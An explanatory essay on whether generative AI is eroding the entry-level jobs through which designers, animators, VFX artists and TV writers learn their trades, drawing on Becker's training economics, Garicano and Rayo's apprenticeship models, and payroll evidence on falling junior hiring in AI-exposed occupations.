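# Does AI remove the first jobs through which creative workers become experts?

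## How beginners in creative work have paid for their training

In design, illustration, advertising, film and most other creative trades, people become experts mainly by working for an expert. Newcomers start with routine tasks, have their work corrected, and move on to harder work over some years. This sequence of jobs is the entry ladder, and workers in their first years on it are juniors. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or video on request, can now do much of the work at the bottom of the ladder. Economists and people in the trades disagree about what effect this will have. Some expect a shortage of experts later because too few people will have had the practice. Others expect the best people to remain better than AI, or newcomers to learn in some other way.

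In a first job, a junior does dull work for an employer and gains mostly tacit knowledge, which is skill that nobody can fully write down and that people pick up by practice and by working beside experts. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we know more than we can tell, and the economist David Autor later called the difficulty of automating such skill "Polanyi's paradox". Marc Lewis, dean of the School of Communication Arts, applies the idea to advertising in Creative Salon's *We automated our apprenticeship. Now someone has to rebuild it* (2026). In his account, juniors wrote forty versions of a line, or carried someone else's idea across fourteen formats, and a senior told them why most of it was bad. After enough of this, they could judge a piece of work in a second without being able to explain their judgement.

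Matt Beane, in *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, finds the same pattern in trades far from advertising. A novice watches an expert, takes over the easy and safe parts, then the risky ones, and eventually guides others. In his view, courses and books teach concepts but not the ability to do the work under pressure. In his clearest example, a trainee surgeon and a senior surgeon both had their hands in the patient for most of two hours during an open prostate operation. Six months later, the hospital used a surgical robot that the senior surgeon could run alone. The trainee still had her job, but she could hope for only about fifteen minutes of easy cutting in a four-hour procedure.

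A first job also helps employers identify talent, though it is unclear how well. According to Scripts & Scribes' *The Assistants* (2019), the writer-producers who run American television series prefer to hire people they know or people a colleague vouches for, so an assistant's job is a chance to get known. Luis Rayo, an economist at the Kellogg School of Management, doubts that employers assign drudgery to test trainees. He argues in Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Trainees Get Stuck with So Much Grunt Work?* (2018) that an employer who wanted to find the clever ones would give them something difficult. He is probably right about tasks such as resizing adverts, but his argument is weaker for television, where months in the same room show whether colleagues can work with a person. Either way, the employer who pays for the trial may lose the talented worker to a rival, a market failure that can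 affect the later supply of experts.

### Four kinds of starter work

In advertising, juniors prepare artwork for publication, search for images, assemble rough mock-ups and write the less exciting copy. An agency creative lists these jobs in *Dawn of the dinosaurs*, an article in *shots* magazine, and considers them a good way to learn the craft. An anonymous agency founder told Digiday, in *Confessions of an agency founder and chief creative officer*, that juniors learn how copy and design fit together by making paid social media and digital ads. Lewis, however, writes that nobody needs three years of resizing to learn what balance is.

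Hand-drawn animation has trained beginners more formally. A key animator draws the main poses of a movement, and an in-betweener draws the frames between them, as Animation Obsessive's *In-Betweening Is an Art Form* explains. Young artists in Japan traditionally joined a studio as in-betweening trainees. They learned how experienced key animators' drawings worked by tracing them, and veterans in the same department gave them specific guidance. The pay was very low. Sakuga Blog's *Anime's Present And Future At Stake* (2020) put the usual rate at 200 to 400 yen a drawing, and reported that several artists now at the top of the trade had started on 7,500 to 15,000 yen a month, roughly 70 to 140 dollars at 2020 exchange rates.

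Training in anime had decayed well before generative AI. Sakuga Blog's *The Long Quest To Fix Anime’s Collapsing Mentorship* (2023) blames stagnant rates, rushed schedules and mass subcontracting overseas, which left few veteran in-betweeners in the studios to teach. Some studios charged young animators rent for their desks if they did not pass the key animation test fast enough. Any measure of AI's effect on this training has to separate it from the older decline.

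In visual effects, the usual starter job is rotoscoping. A roto artist traces around a figure or object, frame by frame if the camera moves, so that compositors, who assemble the finished picture from its layers, can combine it with other images. ScreenSkills' *Roto artist*, a British careers guide, lists the job as entry level and describes it as meticulous and repetitive. The work exercises patience and accurate line drawing. Because compositors use the cut-outs directly, juniors work closely with the people whose job is the next step up.

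*Being a writer's assistant* (August and Thurber, 2003) describes an assistant in a television writers' room who sits in on every meeting, notes down the jokes, storylines and plot points, and also does the research and copying. At busy times the day ends at two or three in the morning. The assistant learns how a room runs and how a show gets made, and a series will occasionally give a promising assistant an episode to write. In *How To Get Hired As A Writer's Assistant*, Michael Jamin says the wait is usually a couple of years. He also warns that the job is not really entry level, and that after 26 years as a television writer he would not qualify for it.

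Tracing a key animator's drawings is practice at drawing, so automating the tracing would remove that practice. A writers' assistant doesn't practice writing by taking notes, but learns by being in the room. Software that takes the notes would remove the reason for having the assistant there.

### Who pays for the teaching

Corrections take up a senior's time, and someone has to bear the cost. The economist Gary Becker, in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), explained why the employer will not. He called training general if it makes a worker more productive at many firms and not only at the one that provides it. Most creative skill is of this kind. Once a junior can do good work, rivals will offer a wage to match, and the firm that did the training must either pay that wage or lose the person. In a fully competitive market the wage rises by as much as the worker's output does, so the firm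 recovers nothing. It will provide general training only if the trainee bears the cost, and the trainee does so by accepting a lower wage:

W₀ = MP₀ − k

Here W₀ is the wage during training, MP₀ is the value of what the trainee produces in that time, and k is what the firm spends on teaching. In a hypothetical example, a junior designer produces 2,500 dollars' worth of banner ads a month, and correcting them costs the firm 700 dollars of a senior colleague's time. The junior designer's wage is then 1,800 dollars a month.

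The economists Bar-Isaac and Leaver trace the worry that firms train too little to Arthur Pigou, who conjectured in 1912 that they would. Becker's answer was that firms need not train too little if workers can pay for their own training. Apprentices of earlier centuries often did pay, in fees or in years of very low wages, as *Beyond Becker* recounts. The problem remains for trainees who have no money and cannot borrow, since a bank cannot repossess a skill if the loan goes unpaid.

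Creative trades have mostly relied on what one can call the training bargain, in which the junior does useful routine work for less than it is worth and receives teaching in return. Rayo and Drew Fudenberg of MIT modelled this bargain mathematically, and Kellogg Insight describes their model with the example of a sushi chef. The novice cannot afford the chef's knowledge up front and cannot credibly promise to pay later, since a fully trained cook can leave and open a restaurant. The novice works for the chef instead, and the work is menial because a beginner knows very little. But a master who profits from cheap help has a reason to teach slowly, and may spread over ten years what the novice could learn in one or two.

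Customers often paid for beginners' training without noticing. In *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, Luis Garicano, Rayo's co-author on later work, gives the example of law firms. A firm can bill a first-year lawyer's contract review at 400 to 600 dollars an hour, which covers the lawyer's salary while they learn. Lewis makes the same point about agencies, where training was cheap because it took place during work the client was already paying for.

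This arrangement depends on the value of the junior's routine work. Suppose AI makes the same banner ads so cheaply that the junior's monthly output is worth 500 dollars instead of 2,500, while the corrections still cost 700. Becker's formula then gives a wage of minus 200, meaning the junior would have to pay the firm 200 dollars a month. Garicano calls this the AI-Becker problem. Firms have always risked losing the people they train to rivals, and now a trainee may not produce enough in the meantime to justify that risk. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo says that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing." AI can also make an advanced trainee more productive, and Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* models when that gain is enough to preserve the arrangement.

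### From starter tasks to a shortage of experts

By late 2026, AI can do much of this starter work. Amanda Singleton, who runs the Brixton Finishing School for newcomers to advertising, says in IPA's *Supercharging young talent in the AI age* that a person can write copy, mock up a campaign or build a presentation far faster than a year earlier. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) describes an image generator that keeps characters, products and brand details consistent between edits. A developer version makes a low-quality draft in as little as six seconds, and people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. Ideogram, a rival, sells a model that edits one part of a picture without changing the rest, at up to 4K resolution, along with tools that resize ads, remove backgrounds and keep lettering editable. In film work, Christian Bull reports that rotoscoping, or cutting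 out a figure, now takes a few clicks, even with hair, and notes that it was a common way into compositing. *Workflow-friendly Anime In-betweening Using Video Generation Models* presents a system that draws in-betweens to the technical standards of existing studio pipelines, even for a character turning around, which older software handled badly.

Getting from there to a lasting loss of skill takes five steps, and any of them can fail.

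1. AI does the starter tasks. A tool that can do a job may still sit unused. The IPA cites research on a 2025 census of over 14,000 advertising employees in which juniors were the least likely to use generative AI regularly, partly because much of their work is still hands-on.
2. Firms hire fewer juniors. The founder who spoke to Digiday had heard private equity investors ask how to shrink the creative payroll, and the talk turned to replacing juniors with AI. But cheaper ads may lead clients to order many more of them, in which case a firm could need as many juniors as before.
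3. The juniors who remain learn less. Academics at Queen's University in Ontario argue in Issues in Science and Technology's *The AI Expertise Paradox* that tools which let novices perform like experts also make them less likely to become experts, since good output no longer takes the struggle that used to build understanding. This step fails if juniors learned from the corrections more than from the tasks, as Lewis believes.
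4. Fewer experts follow. Singleton asks where the next senior strategists and creatives would come from. A trade that drives out most of its beginners, as anime does, could perhaps take in fewer and keep more of them.
5. Fewer people can outperform AI. The level of skill below which a person adds nothing to what AI produces alone is the automation threshold, and it rises as AI improves. In Rayo's worst case society starts to lose knowledge, and the machines carry on with only what they can do by themselves. Against that, Garicano expects one senior with AI to oversee far more work than before, so a smaller number of experts might be enough.

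### Two replies

Some people accept that routine work is disappearing but deny that this threatens creative work at the highest level. Autor holds that high-level judgement remains essential even as routine knowledge work loses value. *AI & Creativity Report 2026*, for which the design and advertising body D&AD gathered the views of 197 creative leaders, concludes that AI left alone tends towards the average and that human judgement raises its output to an award-winning standard. The columnist in *shots* suspects that older creatives will, for once, benefit most.

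They may all be right about today's experts, but those experts learned by working their way up from entry-level jobs. If a fifty-year-old art director outperforms AI in 2026, that is weak evidence that a twenty-three-year-old who has never had the practice can do the same. D&AD warns in the same report that the entry-level jobs which trained future leaders are disappearing.

Others reply that people will become experts by different routes. Richard Bradford, chief people officer of the advertising group dentsu in Northern Europe, says that AI should speed up juniors' growth, not replace them, though he considers lost chances to learn a bigger risk than lost jobs. Singleton describes AI as an always-available coach for students who know nobody in the business. Lewis wants to recreate the feedback without the drudgery. In one of his exercises, a junior gets seven pieces of AI output and must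 reject six, giving reasons a client would accept. In another, the junior writes the brief for a finished piece of work.

In animation, several waves of self-taught artists who posted their work online went straight into professional jobs without doing any in-betweening. But Sakuga Blog found that many of them arrived with raw skills and needed mentoring that their studios were too rushed to give. Netflix has backed a six-month in-betweening course with free tuition and a living stipend, according to South China Morning Post's *As anime demand booms, Netflix’s Japan school trains artists*. Lewis concedes that his exercises take time and produce nothing billable that quarter. This again raises Becker's question of who pays for training when there is no income from banner ads to cover it.

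### How researchers measure the effect

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much people already use it to do. Exposure is high for copywriters, for example, and low for stage carpenters. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of American payroll records, uses both kinds of estimate. The first is a rating of how susceptible each task is to a language model, and the second is a count of the queries to Anthropic's model Claude that concern that task.

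We can't judge whether a job is in danger from high exposure to AI alone, because the danger also depends on how people use it. In substituting use, AI does the task in the worker's place. For example, an agency has it resize a poster into twenty formats and publishes the result. In complementary use, AI helps the worker do the task, as when a copywriter asks it for objections to a draft and then rewrites the draft herself.

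Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The difference is 21 percentage points, and it left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. This gap measures the effect of AI only if employment in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some divergence from before ChatGPT, and they present their figures as descriptive, not causal.

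## When it still pays an employer to train a beginner

Becker's formula covers one month at a time, but a studio that takes on a junior is deciding about several years. It can afford to lose money early on if the junior stays long enough for it to recover the loss. In *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, Garicano and Rayo (2013) worked out how an employer can get a junior to stay. Like the sushi chef's novice, the novice in their model cannot pay, borrow or make a binding promise, and stays only because there is more to learn.

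### Training without AI

In this example, a design studio has one junior, and a designer's yearly output, in thousands of dollars, equals the designer's knowledge. A fully trained designer has knowledge X = 100 and so produces work worth 100,000 dollars a year. The studio and the junior both discount the future at a rate r of 10% a year, so 100 dollars received a year from now is worth about 90 dollars today. Training lasts T years, during which the studio keeps all of the junior's output. After that, the junior keeps it.

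A junior who has reached knowledge Xₜ after t years could quit and produce Xₜ a year alone. If that continues indefinitely, it is worth Xₜ/r. A junior who stays earns nothing until year T and X a year from then on, which is worth e^(−r(T−t))·X/r. Staying is at least as good as quitting if

Xₜ ≤ X·e^(−r(T−t))

The studio earns more from a junior who knows more, so it teaches up to this limit. The junior's knowledge then grows at rate r, here 10% a year, until it reaches X.

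Discounting the output of year t to the present multiplies it by e^(−rt), which gives X·e^(−rT) whatever the year. Over the whole of the training, the studio therefore collects

T·X·e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the studio more years of output, but the junior has to start from a lower level, so each year brings in less. In the example, five years of training are worth $303,000 to the studio, ten years $368,000 and twenty years $271,000. The value peaks where its derivative, X·e^(−rT)·(1 − rT), equals zero, which is at T = 1/r, or ten years.

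The junior's starting knowledge is then X/e, where e is Euler's number, about 2.718. In the example it is 37. The studio has to teach this much for free, because the junior can't begin producing without it. Garicano and Rayo call this the 1/e rule in *Relational knowledge transfers* (2017), the published version of the paper.

In the model, the studio could teach faster, but a fully trained junior would leave at once. The more patient the studio and the junior are, the longer the training takes. At a discount rate of 5%, the best training length for the studio would be twenty years.

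### What AI changes

Rayo tells Kellogg Insight that AI raises the floor of a junior's training and can also raise the ceiling, meaning what a trained person produces with AI's help.

The floor is the automation threshold, A, and the studio must teach a junior at least that much for free. If A is below 37, this costs the studio nothing extra, since it was going to teach the junior that much anyway. If A is higher, the junior starts at A. Knowledge still grows at rate r, so getting from A to X takes

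T = ln(X/A)/r

and the studio collects A·ln(X/A)/r. Here are some cases, again with r at 10% and money in thousands of dollars.

| Case | Trained designer's output (X) | Threshold (A) | X/A | Junior starts at | Years of training | Value to the studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | none | – | 37 | 10 | 368 |
| AI produces half as much as a trained designer | 100 | 50 | 2 | 50 | 6.9 | 347 |
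| AI comes close to a trained designer | 100 | 83 | 1.2 | 83 | 1.9 | 155 |
| AI produces 50 alone and doubles a trained designer's output | 200 | 50 | 4 | 74 | 10 | 736 |
| AI produces 100 alone and doubles a trained designer's output | 200 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 6.9 | 693 |

X/A is the expertise leverage ratio, the output of a fully trained person divided by that of someone just skilled enough to outperform AI. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo prove that if this ratio is above e, training lasts a fixed time and is at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI. As the table shows, the threshold, A, is then lower than the level at which the studio would have started the junior anyway, so profit depends only on the ceiling, X, and rises with it.

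In the lecture slides *AI and the Future of Talent*, Garicano (2025) calls this the "Rule of e" and writes that apprenticeships are safe "only if" the ratio exceeds e. That is too strong. The ratio is only 2 in the second and last cases in the table, but the studio loses just 6% of its profit in the second and earns almost twice what it earned before AI in the last. Below e, apprenticeships are no longer guaranteed to be safe, but profit falls slowly at first and steeply only when AI comes close to matching a trained designer.

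A fixed cost can end training altogether. Suppose recruiting a junior, buying equipment and paying for seniors' time costs the studio 200,000 dollars. With A at 50, the studio still gains 147,000 dollars. It breaks even when A reaches about 77, and at 83 it would lose 45,000 dollars, so it would not hire anyone. Garicano also warns in slides of collapse when the cost of taking people on is high.

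Juniors who get a place gain from the higher threshold, because the studio has to teach them more for free and lets them go sooner. In the model, a place is worth A/r to the junior once the threshold is above X/e. That is 500,000 dollars when A is 50 and 830,000 when it is 83, against 368,000 without AI. At 83, training stops even though it would be worth far more than it costs, because the junior would gladly pay the missing 45,000 dollars but has no money.

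### Two versions of the ratio

*Training in the Age of AI* exists in two versions that define the ratio differently. The definition above comes from the one subtitled *A Theory of Career Viability*. In the other, *A Theory of Apprenticeship Viability*, Garicano and Rayo divide a graduate's output with AI by the output of AI alone. The choice of definition doesn't affect the table, because a junior at the threshold produces exactly as much as AI does.

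In a real studio, the choice of which output to divide by might matter. Suppose an image generator alone produces work worth 50, the least skilled junior worth hiring produces 60 with the generator's help, and a trained designer produces 150. Dividing the designer's output by the generator's gives 3, which is above e (about 2.72), but dividing it by the junior's gives 2.5, which is below e. The derivation supports dividing by the junior's output, since training starts from what the junior can produce.

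A studio would also have trouble measuring either of the two things Rayo suggests a company track, which are what a highly trained person produces with AI and what AI produces on its own. Before a client accepts a poster, a designer has usually chosen it from several and corrected it, so it is hard to say how much of its value came from the generator alone.

### How well the assumptions fit a studio

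The junior in the example earns nothing for ten years. If the studio pays 30,000 dollars a year, the junior has more reason to stay, and the studio can teach more at the start without losing them. The same calculation then gives a starting level of 56 and a value to the studio of 258,000 dollars. A threshold of 50 therefore no longer matters, even though X/A is only 2. So the exact number e applies only to unpaid juniors. A studio that pays a wage makes less from training, but AI has to advance further before it does harm.

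The example also credits a junior above the threshold with everything they produce, which may overstate the result. A client who can get work worth 50 from a machine for almost nothing may pay a designer only for the difference. In that case, a trained designer who produces 100 is worth 50 to the studio, and training a junior brings in 184,000 dollars instead of 347,000. Under this calculation, AI leaves the studio no worse off only if it raises a trained designer's output by at least as much as it can produce alone. An AI that produces 50 alone and raises the designer's output from 100 to 140 would pass the test of e but fail this one. Which calculation is right depends on how clients buy, and this matters more to a studio than which version of the ratio is used.

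AI that only assists people can have the same effect on training as AI that works alone. Garicano's slides separate the two because AI that works alone replaces novices, while AI that gives advice helps them most. But Garicano and Rayo also consider a novice who can produce more than 1/e of full output before any teaching. In that case the expert gives away no knowledge at the start, and training runs from the novice's own level up to full knowledge. If an untrained person can produce 50 with an AI assistant, training therefore shortens to 6.9 years, just as it does when a machine produces 50 by itself. The beginner has less left to learn from the studio and will accept fewer years of work to learn it.

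The example also assumes that the studio teaches instantly, which no studio can do. *Working to Learn* (Fudenberg and colleagues, 2021) limits how fast a novice can learn by working. In its efficient contracts, the novice learns as fast as possible at first, and the master holds back teaching only later. A limit on learning speed makes training less worthwhile for a studio facing AI. If an art school graduate takes two years to reach a threshold of 50, the studio gets nothing useful during those years, and the 347,000 dollars are worth only 284,000 because they come two years late. The teaching in those two years is an additional cost. A rising threshold makes matters worse, because a junior who learns at 10% a year will fall behind an AI that improves faster than that.

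The assumption that juniors cannot pay up front or borrow is roughly right for creative trades, though some have parents with money. Garicano and Rayo find that a novice with cash starts at a higher level of knowledge, and training then proceeds as before. Their result is similar if the graduate later competes with the expert for the same customers. Contracts that require juniors to repay the studio would change more, because the studio could still collect money after they leave.

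### How many juniors a firm needs

A studio with forty designers also has to decide how many juniors to hire, and someone has to replace the seniors who leave. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models a whole market of such firms, in which every senior was once a junior. Each firm has a fixed number of tasks, and a senior completes more of them than a junior. Each period in the model can be thought of as several years.

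Call the number of seniors H and the number of juniors L. In each period a share d of the seniors leave, a share s of the juniors stay, and a share q of the juniors learn enough to become seniors. The number of seniors in the next period is

Hₜ₊₁ = (1 − d)·Hₜ + s·q·Lₜ

In the long run the number of seniors is constant, so the seniors who leave, d·H, must equal the juniors who move up, s·q·L. Rearranging gives the ratio of juniors to seniors:

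L/H = d/(s·q)

Friebel and colleagues call a firm with more juniors than seniors a pyramid, and one with fewer juniors than seniors a diamond. In one of their simulations, 41% of seniors leave each period, half of the juniors stay and 79% of juniors learn the work, so firms need 1.04 juniors per senior. If only a quarter of juniors stayed, firms would need about two per senior. These figures illustrate the idea that a trade such as anime could take in fewer beginners if it kept more of them.

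The formula includes how fast juniors learn but not how much anyone produces. If AI doubled everyone's output, firms with a fixed amount of work would need half as many seniors and half as many juniors, but they would still have to replace every senior who left. In another of the simulations, firms need 7.5 juniors per senior when a tenth of juniors learn the work in each period, 2.5 when three tenths do, and only 0.8 when nearly all do. In the basic model, faster learning is the only change from AI that permanently turns a pyramid into a diamond. If juniors learn less because AI does their practice for them, firms need more juniors to replace the same number of seniors.

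### Lost cohorts

It can take several periods to reach the long-run ratio. Take the simulation with 1.04 juniors per senior, and let AI raise a senior's output from 1.4 tasks to 2.42 while a junior's goes only from 1 to 1.02. With 100 tasks to do, the flow equation gives these numbers:

| Period | Seniors | Juniors | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 41 | 43 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 41 | 1 | 0.02 |
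| 2 | 24 | 40 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 28 | 31 | 1.1 |
| Long run | 29 | 30 | 1.04 |

In period 1 the firm still has its 41 seniors, who can now do 99 of the 100 tasks, so there is work for only one junior. By period 2 many seniors have left and almost no juniors have moved up to replace them. The firm has 24 seniors but will eventually want 29, and it hires 40 juniors to get the work done. So many of them become seniors that hiring drops again in period 3.

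Friebel and colleagues call the people who looked for a first job in period 1 a lost cohort. Those who arrive one period later have an easy start because the freeze created a shortage. If seniors and juniors do complementary work in their model, the freeze also affects pay. The few people hired during a freeze become seniors when seniors are scarce and well paid, while the many hired during the shortage later compete with each other.

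In this example, the swings occur only if AI leaves a senior more than about 1.5 times as productive as a junior. The seniors in the table are 2.4 times as productive. If AI instead raises a senior's output to 1.45 and a junior's to 1.35, beginners still go through a bad period, but a much milder one. The number of juniors falls from 43 to 30 and then climbs steadily to 36.

Matt Garman, head of Amazon's cloud business, has called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard", because ten years later nobody will have learned anything. Yet the managers in the model foresee the shortage and freeze hiring anyway. A firm can hire seniors from elsewhere, so training a junior today does not raise its own future profit. Friebel and colleagues also try a version in which seniors who trained at the firm are more productive there than outsiders. A shortage of these seniors then lowers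 the firm's value, but the firm still hires no extra juniors in advance, because their wages would exceed what the future seniors are worth. As in Becker's problem, each firm leaves the training to the others.

More orders from clients could prevent the freeze. In Friebel and colleagues' model, new firms can enter when AI makes the work cheaper. If clients respond by buying much more, firms need extra people immediately, and they hire juniors because experienced designers take time to train. The freeze may still come later, when this large group has become senior.

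Friebel and colleagues compare their model with American job postings up to the end of 2025. In technology and finance, postings for people with at most two years' experience fell relative to postings for people with at least six. They think this looks more like faster learning than higher productivity, because only faster learning permanently lowers the ratio of junior to senior postings. But a hiring freeze also lowers it for a while, and three years of data aren't enough to distinguish a freeze from faster learning.

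The optimistic long-run result in Friebel and colleagues' model depends on assuming that juniors always produce something worth paying for and that AI never does a task without a person. Garicano and Rayo do not assume this. In period 2 of Friebel and colleagues' model, the firm has too few seniors, so it has to give the remaining tasks to juniors, who get the practice they need to become seniors. If AI could do those tasks alone, the firm could buy more software instead of hiring the 40 juniors. The number of seniors would then keep falling, and there would be no second cohort to benefit from the shortage.

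## Whether employers across the economy are hiring fewer juniors because of AI

Garicano and Rayo describe conditions under which AI leads employers to hire fewer beginners, as do Friebel and colleagues. American payroll records show that employers have hired fewer beginners in jobs exposed to AI since late 2022, but economists still disagree about how much of the fall AI caused.

### The payroll records

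The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms that together employ over 26 million workers. It follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, so that a firm joining or leaving ADP isn't counted as a change in hiring.

The paper ranks occupations by exposure to AI and divides them into fifths. Graphic designers, art directors and producers are in the second most exposed fifth, along with lawyers and financial analysts. Public relations and marketing specialists are in the most exposed fifth. All of these occupations are therefore in the exposed group for which the paper reports its main result, the 19% shortfall in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds.

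For every 1,000 young people in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 890 by June 2026. Had their number grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs, there would have been 1,100. The 19% is the shortfall from 1,100 to 890. About half of it is an actual fall in employment, and the rest is growth that happened only in the less exposed jobs.

Earlier versions of the paper reported 13%, using data up to July 2025, and then 16%, using data up to September 2025. Those versions used a different method, which compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm to remove anything that affects all of a firm's hiring equally. By the new method, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points over the next eleven months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the new, simpler figure because it requires no modelling choices.

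The older method also gives weaker results than it used to. With better links between occupation codes and exposure scores, and with missing codes filled in from workers' own job histories, the within-firm fall was about 7% for the most exposed fifth and 11% for the next, relative to the least exposed fifth. These falls are roughly a third of the raw gap for the most exposed fifth and two thirds for the next. Under the first release's stricter sample rules, the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth is about 5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

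### Young workers and experienced ones

The table compares employment growth between November 2022 and June 2026 in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. It uses data from firms that ADP has served since 2018. A negative number means employment grew more slowly or fell further in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed.

| Age | Gap in percentage points | Gap after controlling for the share of graduates |
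|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the gaps for the youngest group are statistically significant, and the one that controls for education is only weakly significant. Exposed occupations as a whole are not shrinking. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%.

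The shortfall comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young workers. Since 2022, young Americans in jobs exposed to AI have left or lost them less often, and the drop in departures was at least as large as in the least exposed jobs. ProMarket reports a similar pattern in Sweden, where employers with high AI exposure hire fewer 22- to 25-year-olds and the change in departures is about a quarter as large as the change in hiring. Swedish employment protection makes it hard to dismiss staff, but the same pattern appears in the United States without such rules.

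Becker's formula implies that a junior who produces less should earn less. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no clear relationship between AI exposure and the starting pay of young recruits. Employers seem to have adjusted the number of juniors instead of their wages, which is what we would expect if starting pay cannot fall far enough to cover the cost of training. The records contain only base pay, so they would not show a cut in bonuses.

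### Which uses of AI go with fewer jobs

The study draws on Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude to separate substituting from complementary use. For example, telling Claude to format a document counts as substituting, and asking it to explain a concept counts as complementary.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was 8 to 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of substituting use in an occupation. This association weakens with age. Complementary use had no clear association with young workers' employment, but it was associated with about 2 percentage points more growth among workers aged 41 to 49. The data offer some support for the idea that juniors are safer where AI assists people, but they don't show that assistance creates more junior jobs.

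Brynjolfsson and colleagues also had a language model score 7,514 job titles on how much they depend on tacit knowledge and how much on codified knowledge, the kind that books and courses teach. They told the model to count creative thinking as tacit. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs with high codified scores, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in jobs with high tacit scores. Only the result for experienced workers holds after controlling for education. If AI explains that result, experts are benefiting from tacit knowledge, which beginners used to acquire in the jobs employers now fill less often.

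### Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, eight months after American interest rates began to rise. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and a firm that wants to save money can stop hiring more easily than it can dismiss people. A halt in hiring hurts beginners most because they depend on new openings. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet's *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) as one of the works that raises interest rates as an explanation for weaker junior hiring.

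Their main reply is that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be the ones least exposed to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity barely changes the gap for the youngest workers, from 17.9 points to 17.8. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. But the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. It also doesn't distinguish young workers from old, so it may understate the effect of the 2022 rate increases on junior office jobs.

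Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concede in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that once they control for changes in each firm's overall employment, the fall in employment among young workers in AI-exposed jobs becomes significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes, so the drop in the first year after ChatGPT is weak evidence of AI's effect.

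Exposed jobs were also already losing ground before ChatGPT, as Morgan Frank and co-authors documented in 2026. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The pandemic gain was gone by late 2022, and relative employment then fell about 17 points further. The end of the boom therefore can't explain the whole decline, but the boom does weaken the assumption that the two groups of jobs would have moved in parallel without AI.

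### Education, remote work and national surveys

Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap for the youngest workers, from 17.9 points to 9.1. Among firms followed only since 2021, the gap shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. The control removes part of AI's real effect if AI is best at the knowledge that colleges teach. But if the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, the control keeps that from being mistaken for an effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range. They also find that among occupations with few graduates, those more exposed to AI did worse, so a poor market for graduates cannot fully explain the gap.

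Remote work is probably the most serious rival explanation, because it could affect beginners in particular. Seniors who work from home can't easily watch juniors work, which makes teaching them harder. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined remote work and AI together in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), using online professional profiles and job postings. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the link between AI exposure and junior hiring no longer held once Lambert and Schindler accounted for remote work.

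Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same calculation on ADP's records and got the opposite result, so the question remains unsettled. In 2025, each standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with a junior share of new hires 1.5 percentage points lower than in 2019, while remote work had no negative association. However, they defined juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate for 2018 was also 0.6 points lower than for 2019, so it can change by a fair amount without generative AI.

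The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points at ADP's clients but 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The margin of error for the survey's estimate includes zero. Most of the discrepancy comes from education, health and public administration, and some may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources show similar gaps, of 23 and 21 points. Advertising agencies, design studios and film companies mostly belong to these industries. The 19% figure is therefore doubtful for the whole economy, but the national survey is consistent with a large gap in the industries nearest to creative work.

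### Firms that adopt AI

ADP's records do not identify firms by name, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot tell which firms use AI and can only compare states. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it little. In their research review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) attribute the earlier 13% figure to companies adopting AI, but the payroll study measured jobs' exposure to AI, not whether companies had adopted it.

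Two other studies do compare adopters with other firms. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses the LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up fewer than 4% of the firms but employed about 16% of the workers.

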